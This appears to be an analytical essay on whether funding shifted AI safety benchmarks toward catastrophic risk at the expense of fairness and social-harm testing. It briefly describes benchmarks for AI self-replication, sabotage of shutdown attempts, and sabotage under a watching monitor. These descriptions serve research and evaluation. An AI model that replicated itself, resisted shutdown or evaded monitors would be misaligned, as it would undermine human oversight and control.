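*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, also describes growth on both sides. It finds that rising interest in safety led researchers, mostly at universities, to create more datasets and more varied ones. In one two-month period of 2024, for example, researchers released datasets on bias against social groups and on whether models seek power.

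Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, come closer to the kind of count needed to address this dispute. They searched academic databases and conference proceedings for benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely, and found 40 published between April 2023 and March 2026. The first author assigned each benchmark one or more main risks from a list of ten. The team then had three AI models look for mistakes, but no second person classified the benchmarks independently.

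Sorting their list by the year each benchmark first appeared gives a short series. A benchmark can be in more than one row, and the table leaves out four of the ten risks, including direct misuse.

| Main risk tested | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 benchmarks | 2 | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| Attacks through planted instructions or corrupted memory | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
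| Several agents interacting | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of human control | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Privacy and data | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row on loss of human control fits what the critics would expect. There were no such benchmarks before 2025, and six appeared within about a year. One, RepliBench, uses 86 tasks to test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Another tests whether models sabotage attempts to shut them down. Grants awarded in 2024 could plausibly have produced benchmarks in 2025, though Li and colleagues didn't record who funded the benchmarks.

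Other rows in the table fit the critics' account less well. Privacy benchmarks also became more common, and as many of the 40 deal mainly with privacy as with loss of control. The two largest groups concern agents that attackers hijack and agents that mislead each other. A company that lets an agent read its email has reason to worry about both, even if its managers aren't concerned about human extinction.

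Seven of the 40 benchmarks touch on reliability, but none was designed mainly to test it. This is weak support for the complaint that researchers neglect whether products work, because Li and colleagues searched only for safety benchmarks. They would probably have missed a test of whether a coding agent gives consistent results.

They also deliberately excluded general tests for bias and toxic language, and tests that measure only how well an agent performs, such as SWE-bench. Cybench isn't on their list either. Their series can show that tests for loss of control grew, but it can't show whether they grew faster than tests for bias, or how much hacking benchmarks grew.

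### What was in 194,955 benchmark questions

In August 2025, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger count that seemed to contradict the critics. It checked which risks every question in six benchmarks covered. The risks came from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

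The six benchmarks are very different in size:

- **MMLU:** 115,700 questions in 57 subjects, drawn from academic and professional exams.
- **BBQ:** 58,492 questions designed to reveal social bias.
- **CommonsenseQA:** 10,962 questions that need common sense.
- **Big Bench Hard:** 6,511 questions from tasks that models had found difficult.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** 2,500 questions written by experts.
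- **TruthfulQA:** 790 questions designed to draw out false answers.

Prandi and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with every capability and tendency it tested. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination (presenting false or unsupported information as fact), and 31.2% concerned reliability. Of the 194,955 questions, 31 concerned offensive hacking and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. They concluded that public benchmarks alone couldn't show whether a developer had assessed the risks in the EU code.

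#### Percentages of what?

In their abstract, Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% and 31.2% as shares of "regulatory-relevant questions", but their detailed counts show that these are shares of all questions. Questions labelled as hallucination make up 93% of TruthfulQA, 77% of MMLU and 7% of BBQ. The 61.6% is the unweighted average across all six benchmarks, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA affect it as much as the 115,700 in MMLU.

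A question can also have several labels, so the percentages for different risks overlap. Added together, the averages for all the risks come to about 136%. The choice of denominator changes the results considerably:

| Method | Hallucination | Reliability | Bias | Hacking and weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of each benchmark's questions | 61.6% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 0.02% |
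| Share of all 194,955 questions | 53.7% | 18.6% | 28.9% | 0.02% |
| Share of all labels | 49.2% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 0.02% |

Bias ranks third by the first method but second by the other two, because BBQ is so large. BBQ supplies about 96% of the bias questions. Without it, bias would make up about 1% of the remaining questions.

Prandi and colleagues also report a misleading figure of 88.2% for the benchmarks' "coverage" of harmful manipulation. They added the labels for hallucination, bias and three other categories, then divided by the number of questions, so a question with two of those labels counts twice. Only 642 questions were labelled as testing whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Similarly, their 1.7% coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes from 3,396 labels, of which only 17 are for knowledge of those threats.

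#### Why this doesn't refute the critics

Five of the six benchmarks came out in 2022 or earlier, before Open Philanthropy's first call, so they can't show what researchers chose to build once the money was available. Only Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, is recent enough to do so.

The selection also left out the specialised tests that the critics have in mind. Prandi and colleagues began with 23 benchmarks that appeared in documents from five large developers. These included SecureBio, a biology test, and BBQ, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used. They kept BBQ and dropped SecureBio, then added Humanity's Last Exam even though it was in none of the documents they reviewed. The sample didn't include Cybench or LAB-Bench, both funded by Open Philanthropy.

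The zeros therefore don't mean that no tests existed. Researchers had published RepliBench in April 2025, four months earlier, and by June they had released SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can carry out sabotage while a monitor watches it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that developers use confidential outside evaluations. They were asking a different but reasonable question, whether the benchmarks that companies most often disclose are good enough to demonstrate compliance.

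Some of the labels are also hard to interpret. A factual question in MMLU could count as a test of hallucination if a model could get it wrong, even though a wrong answer might only show that the model didn't know. Much of the 61.6% is really general knowledge. Likewise, the 31.2% for reliability doesn't mean that everyday reliability was well covered. Prandi and colleagues say that none of the six benchmarks systematically tests whether a model gives the same answer from one day to the next.

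The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look especially odd. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination, and 1,855 as testing reliability. It probably gave all three labels to mostly the same questions, which seems wrong for an exam of expert knowledge.

The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the broad results for common subjects such as bias. But Gemini labeled so few questions as hacking that a sample of 597 would have only about a one in ten chance of including one, so the check can't show whether Gemini missed others.

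Still, the study is evidence against an exaggerated version of the criticism, because tests for catastrophic risk had not taken over the benchmarks that developers commonly reported by August 2025. Prandi and colleagues go further and say that the dominance of hallucination, bias and reliability "crowds out" tests for other serious risks. The critics make almost the opposite complaint, but a count of questions can't show that either kind of test crowds out the other.

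### How the unit changes the answer

The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor measure of the work that went into it. Researchers can write one sentence about a job applicant and produce dozens of questions by changing the applicant's name, age or religion. But a single hacking task might need a working computer network, a hidden flaw and an expert to confirm that the flaw is exploitable.

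Adding Cybench's 40 tasks and LAB-Bench's 2,457 questions to Prandi and colleagues' sample would bring it to eight benchmarks. Questions about hacking, biology or weapons would make up only 1.3% of the new total, even if every LAB-Bench question counted as testing a dangerous capability. But two of the eight benchmarks, or 25%, would be about hacking or biology.

Counting whole benchmarks avoids some of this distortion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched papers from major conferences and a preprint library for the word "benchmark" along with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "bias" and "privacy". Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) tested known risks in predetermined ways. Another 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers expected but didn't fully understand. Five covered problems known from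 other research but usually overlooked in safety testing, and two explored unforeseen behaviour.

That scheme is useful for finding blind spots, but it doesn't separate catastrophic risk from social harm. Yu and colleagues put Cybench in the same group as StereoSet, the stereotype test that Open Philanthropy named as an example of work it wouldn't fund.

Their list of 210 benchmarks is more helpful. Judging only by names and titles, at least 20 are about bias or fairness, and three (Cybench, CVE-Bench and WMDP) are clearly about hacking, software vulnerabilities or weapons of mass destruction. Both numbers are minimums, because the list gives only the authors' names for many benchmarks. The search terms also favoured social-impact work, since they included "bias" and "fairness" but not "cyber" or "biosecurity". LAB-Bench doesn't appear on the list by name.

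Depending on the unit, social-impact tests either vastly outnumber catastrophic-risk tests or are equally common:

| What one counts | Catastrophic risk | Social impact |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in six benchmarks (Prandi and colleagues) | 48 on hacking or weapons | 56,249 on bias |
| Safety benchmarks, judged by name (Yu and colleagues) | At least 3 on hacking, software vulnerabilities or weapons | At least 20 on bias or fairness |
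| Agent-safety benchmarks (Li and colleagues) | 6 on loss of control | 6 on privacy |
| Benchmarks in five developers' documents (Prandi and colleagues) | 1, SecureBio | 1, BBQ |

None of these comparisons shows more tests for catastrophic risk than for social impact, which is some evidence that catastrophic risk had not come to dominate evaluation as a whole. Evaluation could still have shifted toward catastrophic risk, because a small category can grow quickly and still be small. The result in the third row also depends on counting privacy as a social harm, although some of the privacy benchmarks test whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data.

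The last row is about how much benchmarks are used, which can differ greatly from how many are produced. *SafetyPrompts* finds that developers and popular benchmark collections use only a small fraction of the available safety datasets, with little consistency in which ones they choose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says responsible-AI benchmarking is increasing, but Stanford HAI also notes that developers' reporting of the results remains sparse. A university could therefore publish ten new fairness benchmarks without any developer reporting results on them for a new model.

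Counting new benchmarks is a better way to measure what researchers work on than counting the questions in them, and counting working hours would be better still. To measure what governments and customers hear, it makes more sense to count the results that developers publish. Citations show which benchmarks other researchers notice, but a bias test from 2020 has had much longer to collect them than a hacking test from 2024, so a fair comparison would use the same period after each test's release.

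### The count that nobody has made

A count that could settle the matter would cover benchmarks first released from early 2022 to the end of 2025. Starting almost two years before the first call would show whether tests for catastrophic risk were already becoming more common. Researchers would use equally thorough lists of search terms for both kinds of risk and for reliability. They would also need to look beyond academic papers, because companies and government institutes sometimes publish tests on their own websites.

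Two people would sort each benchmark independently, without knowing who funded it. They would have a separate category for general tests such as MMLU and report results under both a strict and a broad definition of catastrophic risk. SWE-bench would count only under the broad one. For every year, the researchers would publish the number and share of benchmarks in each category.

Anyone comparing benchmarks over time would have to keep the scope the same throughout. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, changed its scope between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to complement a UN panel with a broader remit, though they kept sections on reliability and jobs. Someone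 who compared the benchmarks cited in the two editions might find a shift toward catastrophic risk even if researchers had published the same mix of benchmarks in both years.

Much of the data is already public. Weidinger and colleagues' list covers the period before the grants, Li and colleagues recorded the year of each agent benchmark, and Yu and colleagues published their coding of all 210 benchmarks. Adding dates and subjects to that last list would be a quick start but not enough, because Yu and colleagues stopped collecting benchmarks once additional ones revealed no new patterns. That is a sensible way to find out what is wrong with benchmarks, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of their subjects.

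The count would also need to record each benchmark's funders, its approximate cost, and whether any developer reported a score on it within a year. If the grants changed the field, tests on hacking, AI research and biology should have become more common from mid-2024, when the first funded projects could have finished, and many of the papers introducing the new tests should acknowledge the grants. If tests without such funding increased just as quickly, the grants probably weren't the main cause.

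## Whether the money displaced work on fairness and social harm

Tests for catastrophic risk could have become much more common after 2023 without reducing fairness research. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether the money displaced that research. The best available evidence is about related questions, such as what developers publish about their models and whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms.

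### What developers report about social impact

The most detailed evidence comes from a study that Reuel and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They collected what developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and September 2025, along with 248 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the post-release sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 were developers' evaluations of their own models, and 20 contained both.

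They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotyping, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the report doesn't mention an evaluation.
- **1:** it mentions one vaguely, for instance by saying that the company checks for bias.
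- **2:** it gives a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, but says little about the method.
- **3:** it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the test and interpret the result.

Two people independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

Third parties clearly gave more detail, averaging 2.64 to developers' 0.77, but the two averages aren't quite comparable. The researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of the seven subjects, so a paper generally had to test one of them to be included. They included a developer's release report whether or not it mentioned any of the subjects, and gave it a 0 for each one it left out. The 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published months after release, which tend to be more thorough. The average for the release reports alone is about 0.56.

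Reuel and colleagues give average scores for each quarter. Weighting those by the number of models produces yearly averages:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotyping | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
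| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The score for bias fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. The score for environmental costs fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2023, then fell again in 2025. The scores for sensitive content and unequal performance changed much less after 2023. Developers never said much about privacy or labour.

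Some of the decline could come from changes in which companies were releasing models. Chinese developers averaged 0.25 on bias and American developers averaged 1.09, so a growing share of Chinese releases would lower the overall average even if no company changed its reporting. But Reuel and colleagues still found a decline when they compared successive releases by the same company. Meta reported its bias tests in some detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern.

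The decline in bias reporting may also have ended. The average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. The third-quarter average covers only 11 models, so three thorough reports could account for the whole increase.

### What the interviews add

In September and October 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people who develop or run evaluations, five of whom worked for companies. One company employee said that bias wasn't a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

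The first employee also said evaluations often run only if they help people adopt the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. An academic said companies focus on toxic output because they already see it as a corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance matter less to their reputation. This could explain why reporting on sensitive content held up better than reporting on bias.

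Others said the work is hard. One company evaluator said most social impacts had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. Someone at a nonprofit mentioned a lack of research staff.

None of the interviewees quoted in the study blamed philanthropists or said that tests for catastrophic risk had taken over their time. But the interview guide covered barriers such as time, legal risk and resources, and had no question about competition from other kinds of tests. A shortage of staff could also be a sign that colleagues had moved to biosecurity.

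### Why the decline doesn't show a swap

Reuel and colleagues left out reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research (another outside evaluator) because they cover subjects such as biosecurity. They also didn't score developers' own tests for catastrophic risk. Their results therefore can't show whether Meta replaced its bias tests with hacking tests or simply dropped them.

The study also measures reporting rather than research. A company might still test for bias without publishing the results, and universities might publish more bias research while companies publish less.

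A rough comparison of companies gives no sign of a simple trade-off between work on catastrophic risk and work on bias. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have elaborate policies on catastrophic risk, and they also scored well above the industry average of 0.76 for reporting on bias. Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, while Mistral averaged 0.27 and Stability AI scored 0. But large companies can afford to do more of everything, so Anthropic might have reported even more on bias if it had focused less on biological weapons.

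### Other possible causes

Several things changed at about the same time as the grants, and each would have somewhat different effects:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | Less fairness work by researchers who took the grants, or in groups that lost staff to funded projects |
| Company incentives | Fewer published tests that could embarrass a company, and more that help it sell products |
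| American politics | Less work on bias and the environment from 2025, mainly in the United States |
| Government demand and safety policies | More tests for the risks that laws and policies name, with or without grants |
| More capable models | Harder tests wherever models improve, including in subjects that safety funders don't care about |

#### Company incentives

The interviews fit this explanation well, and so does earlier research. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that existing evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than the interests of the public or regulators. It also found that people had little incentive to build tests for the public interest, that testing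 took a lot of money and labour, and that outsiders struggled to get access without an existing relationship with the company.

The institute did these interviews between January and April 2024, before Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks closed and before Cybench came out, so benchmarks from that call can hardly have caused the problem. A regulator worried about biological weapons would have had just as much trouble getting a suitable test, so the complaint also isn't specific to fairness.

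*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only nine (11%) were about testing for dangerous capabilities. The largest group, 31 papers (39%), was about improving the use of human feedback in training, which can make a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to offend people.

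Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies do safety research partly for their reputation, partly to comply with regulation, and partly to make their products more useful. They counted only research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, so they can't show what happened to fairness research. They also couldn't count unpublished work, which might include many tests for biological weapons. But dangerous-capability tests were evidently not the main kind of safety research these companies published.

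#### American politics

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered bias and civil rights as well as security. That spring the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants it said no longer matched its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. These changes gave companies a reason to talk less about bias and left some university researchers with less money to study it.

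The decline in bias reporting began before Trump took office, so his administration's policies could not have started it. The average score for bias fell from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second half. It rebounded in the third quarter of 2025, while he was in office. Politics may have kept the score low in between, as the interviewee's comment suggests.

Environmental reporting fits the political explanation somewhat better, since its average score fell from 0.65 in 2024 to 0.23 in 2025. But Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores show a larger drop earlier, from an average of 1.71 in 2022 to 0.63 in the first three quarters of 2023, although they say the significant decrease came after the third quarter of 2023. Open Philanthropy didn't open its call until November 2023, so the call can't explain the earlier drop either.

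Bias reporting fell at about the same time as the grants, many of which Open Philanthropy awarded in 2024. But that money went to outside researchers, while Meta's and OpenAI's own employees write their release reports. The grants could have affected those reports only indirectly, for instance by making catastrophic risk seem more respectable to test. Government pressure fits the timing equally well, since 16 companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

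The cancelled federal grants make displacement harder to measure now. If universities published fewer bias tests in late 2025, philanthropists might have drawn researchers to other work, or the government might have stopped funding them. A study that covers only the years through 2024 would avoid this problem but miss many of the effects of grants awarded that year.

#### Government demand and safety policies

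Governments wanted tests for severe risks whether or not philanthropists paid for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models for "systemic risks". Britain and the United States had set up new safety institutes and secured voluntary commitments from major companies to let the institutes test their models. France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had institutes with similar mandates. Companies with if-then policies also needed to know whether their models had crossed the thresholds in those policies.

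Britain's institute ran its own call for evaluations of extreme risks, and Coefficient Giving lists that call as useful background in its 2025 request for proposals. Without the grants, the institute might well have commissioned similar hacking benchmarks. If so, the grants made little difference to the balance between evaluations of hacking and evaluations of fairness.

Government demand and the grants weren't fully independent, since some of the same people were behind both. A study that treated all government demand as a separate cause would understate the funders' influence.

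#### More capable models

Models also improved so quickly that researchers needed harder tests. Coefficient Giving cites GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as an example. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, while the previous best score was 56% and experts with PhDs scored 69.7%. Once several models can answer nearly all the questions, a test no longer helps researchers compare them.

This explains the growth of difficult tests in coding, mathematics and hacking. It also explains why researchers began testing for abilities such as self-replication, since there was little point in giving that test to a model that couldn't use a computer. But it doesn't explain why companies reported less about bias. A model that is better at chemistry can still assume that a nurse is a woman, so improving capabilities would be a reason to add tests for new dangers without dropping the old ones.

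### Did the funded tests influence governments?

The evidence that the grants influenced official testing is much stronger than the evidence that they displaced other work. The British and American institutes used LAB-Bench and Cybench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and ran both sets of tests within about six months of Cybench's publication. Coefficient Giving says that testers had also used other funded tasks privately.

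The critics' account of default benchmarks would predict this outcome. A grant paid for a test, the test was ready when governments needed one, and its results added to what governments knew about the models. Through its benchmark call, Open Philanthropy made no comparable grant to build a racial bias test that the institutes could use.

But the British institute also influenced Coefficient Giving. In 2025 the funder encouraged applicants to build their tests with Inspect, the institute's free software, and took several of its research questions from the institute's list of priorities. It then gave the government tests to answer those questions, so it was partly following the government's agenda.

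The institutes' use of these benchmarks also doesn't show that funding displaced work on fairness. If Cybench hadn't existed, an official looking for a hacking test would probably have chosen another hacking test, not a bias test. Showing displacement would require evidence that an institute had planned a fairness test and dropped it because a funded alternative was available.

### Could the same researchers do both?

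Grants for work on catastrophic risks can pull people away from fairness research only if some fairness researchers are willing and able to switch. Roytburg and Miller offer some evidence on this. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

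Safety and ethics researchers mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. They also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of five or fewer steps connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

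If hardly anyone moves between the groups, a grant for a hacking benchmark is unlikely to take a fairness researcher away from her work. Roytburg and Miller also say that separate funding streams help keep the groups apart, which would support the defenders' claim that the money was additional, but they didn't collect data on funding.

The groups also overlap more than the main figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both lists. Many of them could presumably apply for either kind of grant.

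The people most likely to respond to money may be missing from this analysis. Roytburg and Miller's network excludes authors with only one paper, which removed 78% of the authors, probably including most new doctoral students. If a student who hasn't chosen a field joins a laboratory because it has a paid position, the grant behind that position can draw her away from fairness research without her being recorded as leaving it.

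The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers are mild evidence against the idea that safety had come to dominate these conferences. But the counts combine six years, so they can't show a trend, and "safety" here includes work on making models robust to unusual data. Most of the papers in either group may not introduce any tests.

### Did warnings about extinction distract people?

Many critics worried at least as much about catastrophic risks drawing attention away from other harms as about grants, and researchers have tested the concern about attention more directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.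 They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias.

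The study provides little evidence about grants. Readers can become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another, but a dollar granted to one project can't also go to another. Reading a few headlines is also very different from spending years in a field where most of the jobs are in one subject. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

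*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and institutional agendas. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The experiments and this argument could both be right, because a government might neglect a problem that its citizens still care about.

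A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to check the claim against events in 2023. The poster, who worked in AI governance and leaned toward the side worried about extinction, looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and, most relevant here, grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of news coverage about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

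Those increases make it hard to argue that the publicity caused an immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms. They don't rule out displacement, since foundations take months to arrange grants and Ford might otherwise have given even more. The poster's coverage also ended before Open Philanthropy awarded its evaluation grants. The British government's AI summit that November provides some support for the critics' view, since three of its four round tables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk.

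The poster's analysis of internet searches was less convincing. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League also tended to rise, while searches for copyright tended to fall. The calculation assumed that no other event affected both searches for existential risk and searches for the other two topics, an assumption the poster described as wrong.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains why such assumptions matter. It breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether talk of existential risk caused the supposed effect at each step. For instance, critics say that such talk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and faster progress then made more people worry about existential risk.

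ChatGPT's success gave philanthropists a reason to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities. It also put companies under commercial pressure to release models quickly and write less about those models' social impact. Tests for catastrophic risk could therefore have increased while reporting on bias declined, even if neither trend affected the other.

### How to test for displacement

The most direct test would compare researchers who received a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Open Philanthropy would need to share its reviewers' rankings, perhaps confidentially. An independent team could then count each applicant's publications on fairness, social harm and everyday reliability for two or three years each before and after the decision.

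Suppose the successful applicants had published an average of one fairness paper a year before the call and 0.6 afterwards, while those who narrowly missed out went from 1 to 0.9. The second group's decline would suggest that 0.1 of the 0.4 fall would have happened anyway, so the grants would have displaced about 0.3 papers a year for each successful applicant. Across the 17 identified grants, that comes to about five papers a year, or 1% of the roughly 490 ethics papers a year in Roytburg and Miller's sample.

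The real number could be larger or smaller. A big grant pays for students and engineers, so the team would have to follow whole laboratories rather than just the professors who applied. It would also need to check whether the rejected applicants got similar funding elsewhere. If they did, the funded and rejected groups would look similar even if funding in general had pulled people away from fairness research.

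With only 17 grants, only a large effect could be distinguished from chance. Adding applicants to the 2025 call would help, though cancelled federal grants might have affected them too. The comparison would also miss fairness researchers who never applied because the 2023 call excluded their work. To study them, one could check whether fairness groups had more trouble recruiting students in departments where a colleague won a grant than in departments where a colleague nearly won one.

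A separate check on companies would be easier, because Reuel and colleagues have published their data. Someone could score the same 186 release reports, on the same scale, for their coverage of biology, hacking and autonomy. If companies had swapped one kind of test for another, their bias scores should fall in the same releases where detailed tests for dangerous capabilities first appear. If both scores fell together, the companies were probably just becoming more secretive.

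## Whether a tilt toward catastrophic risk would be a mistake

If the grants did move evaluation toward catastrophic risk, whether that was a mistake depends on the standard, and people in this dispute use at least three. Some ask which dangers can be expected to do the most harm. Others ask where another dollar would do the most good, given what everyone else is spending. Still others ask who has the right to set research priorities.

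These standards can conflict. Engineered pandemics might be the worst danger and yet already be covered by so many tests that another would add little. A parliament could vote properly to spend its whole testing budget on bioweapons and waste most of the money, while a billionaire could choose the right tests without a mandate from anyone.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If AI adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, or 10 if the chance is one in 100,000. Nobody has the data to tell which of those probabilities is closer to the truth. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that experts still can't agree on how much AI changes the danger.

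The same multiplication can make small everyday risks look large. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in 100,000 of them came to serious harm each year, for instance by following bad medical advice, that would be 7,000 people. This rate is also invented. Even with real rates, one would have to weigh 7,000 cases of serious harm against 1,000 expected deaths, and counting the lives of future generations would add far more to the catastrophic side.

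Funders also can't use expected harm alone to decide which tests to fund. A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, and it adds less if similar tests already exist.

### The next dollar

An invented example shows how much depends on other people's spending. Suppose there are only two areas of testing, social harm and catastrophic risk, and the value of testing in each rises with the logarithm of total spending on it. Each doubling then adds the same value, so going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $90 million to $180 million. Let C be total spending on catastrophic risk, S total spending on social harm, and w the weight of catastrophic risk relative to social harm. The total value is:

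w × ln(C) + ln(S)

One more dollar adds w/C if it goes to catastrophic risk and 1/S if it goes to social harm.

Suppose a new funder has $25 million. Others already spend $90 million on social harm and $10 million on catastrophic risk, and the two areas matter equally, so w is 1. The funder's first dollar does nine times as much good in catastrophic risk as in social harm. The advantage then shrinks, but even the last dollar does more good in catastrophic risk, because spending there has reached only $35 million and 1/35 is greater than 1/90. The funder should therefore give all $25 million to catastrophic risk, and should do the same even if social harm mattered two and a half times as much.

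If others spend $10 million on each area, the funder should split the money evenly. Giving everything to catastrophic risk is best only if catastrophic risk matters at least 3.5 times as much as social harm.

| Others spend on social harm | Others spend on catastrophic risk | Weight of catastrophic risk (w) | Best use of the $25 million | Catastrophic risk's share of all spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
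| $90 million | $10 million | 1 | All to catastrophic risk | 28% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 1 | $12.5 million to each | 50% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 2 | $20 million to catastrophic risk, $5 million to social harm | 67% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 3.5 | All to catastrophic risk | 78% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 1 | All to social harm | 72% |

In the top row, one funder gives nothing to work on social harm, yet the field still spends 72% of its money on it. One funder's priorities therefore don't prove that the whole field is skewed, and Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund fairness benchmarks in 2023 can't settle the question by itself. Records of what others spent that year are incomplete, so it is hard to say which row is closest to what happened.

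The example favors neglected areas because the logarithm makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable as spending on an area approaches zero. But some areas get little money because nobody knows how to test them usefully. The example also assumes that a lack of money is what limits testing. A researcher who helped run the biology trial by Hong and colleagues writes in a post for METR (2026) that the main barrier to more trials is talent, especially people who can manage operations. That trial took four people more than a year.

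The best choice can also reverse within a few years, as the bottom row suggests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of that money is for finding medicines and vaccines, but whatever the lab spends on preventing misuse makes a philanthropist's next dollar for biological testing less useful than it was in 2023.

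### Hacking in 2026

The best evidence for having started early comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them, so it could no longer measure their limits well.

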